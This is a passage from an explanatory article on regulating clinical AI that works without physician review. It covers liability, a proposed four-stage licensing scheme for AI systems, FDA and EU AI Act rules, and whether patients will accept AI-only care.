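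Removing the human makes it clearer that she isn't to blame for an error, but leaves open whether to blame the developer, who may have built a faulty system, or the hospital, which may have used it on patients it didn't suit. Axios reported in August 2026 that liability for AI errors remained largely unaddressed. Bergman would give real responsibility to the institution that uses the AI, which would have to test it on its own patients and set up ways to report harm and pass on difficult cases. Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI*, a proposal for state legislation, would instead limit damages for losses such as pain and suffering when companies follow the rules of a supervised trial scheme. Such a limit could attract more companies to the market, but would weaken their incentive to prevent harm and leave some injured patients with less compensation.

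### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Emanuel and Wachter disagree about how much physicians add to AI, but they agree on how to regulate AI that works without them. With Bergman, they proposed a licensing system in *JAMA* on April 29, 2026. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reproduces their definition of autonomous clinical AI, which is AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. As Bergman explains to Penn LDI, an AI system would have to go through four stages:

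1. It scores at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist examinations.
2. It treats a set number of patients under supervision, while clinicians review the cases, much as new doctors do in residency.
3. It receives a licence for a defined set of tasks in a particular setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe.
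4. It has to renew the licence every year or two and remains subject to monitoring.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the system, and its certificates would bind the states. The proposal builds on *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). After a bill in Congress proposed letting AI prescribe drugs without human approval, the paper examined whether regulators should license AI.

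Licensing suits a general-purpose system better than a single test of accuracy, but exams and supervised practice often miss rare, severe errors. If an AI system made one such error in every 5,000 cases, there would be an 82% chance that a supervised period of 1,000 cases included none. Medicine accepts a similar risk with new doctors, but an unsafe AI system could harm patients at every site that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Monitoring after the licence is granted therefore matters more for AI than for doctors.

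Withdrawing a licence would also be harder. If a regulator suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually see her patients, but suspending an AI system that runs 500 clinics with no physicians might force all of them to close on the same day. The regulator might therefore hesitate to act on early signs of trouble, unless each clinic had a fallback.

### What the law requires now

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The rule makes sense if doctors who can check the advice use it well, but in the experiments on assisted readers, those who could check it often still didn't use it well.

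The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise autonomous devices for specific uses, as it did with the retinal screening system. Bressman and colleagues count more than 1,000 AI tools that the agency has cleared, mostly for narrow tasks. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which explores rating the risk of these devices on two scales and testing their competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the FDA asks 26 questions, including how to monitor devices after they reach the market. Comments are due by October 19 (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

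Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention automation neglect, which hurt readers' performance more than automation bias did in many of the medical studies. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a hospital might be able to comply by monitoring the AI instead of reviewing every case.

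These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has moved the start of its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What patients will accept

Patients may object to AI alone even if it is safer on average. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". Suppose that, in a large group of patients, reviewed care leads to 10 avoidable deaths and AI alone leads to 6. People who consider a death caused by a machine twice as bad would count the 6 deaths as 12 and prefer reviewed care, although 4 more patients would die.

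Whether a health system should follow that preference depends on the reason for it. Patients may want someone who can explain what went wrong and answer for it, and better liability rules could meet that demand. They may also fear that the same fault will harm many others, which is reasonable when one system runs at every site. But if they simply find machine errors more upsetting, it is hard to see why this should outweigh four lives. A health system would still have to consider that reaction, because patients who lose trust may avoid care and be harmed as a result.

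The evidence on what patients want is limited and mixed. John Whyte of the AMA asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want AI to treat them in an emergency room, but he offered no data. In the study of written consultations described earlier, participants wanted doctors to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Yet every young person assigned to an autonomous eye examination in the ACCESS trial completed it, although the families had already agreed to take part in the trial. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes ChatGPT Health as widely used, but using a chatbot for advice is different from letting it make the final decision.

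None of this shows what patients would choose if they knew how accurate each option was and how long they would have to wait for a doctor. A clinic could find out by offering them the choice. It would then have to keep enough doctors for everyone who preferred one, which is hardest where the shortage makes AI alone most attractive.
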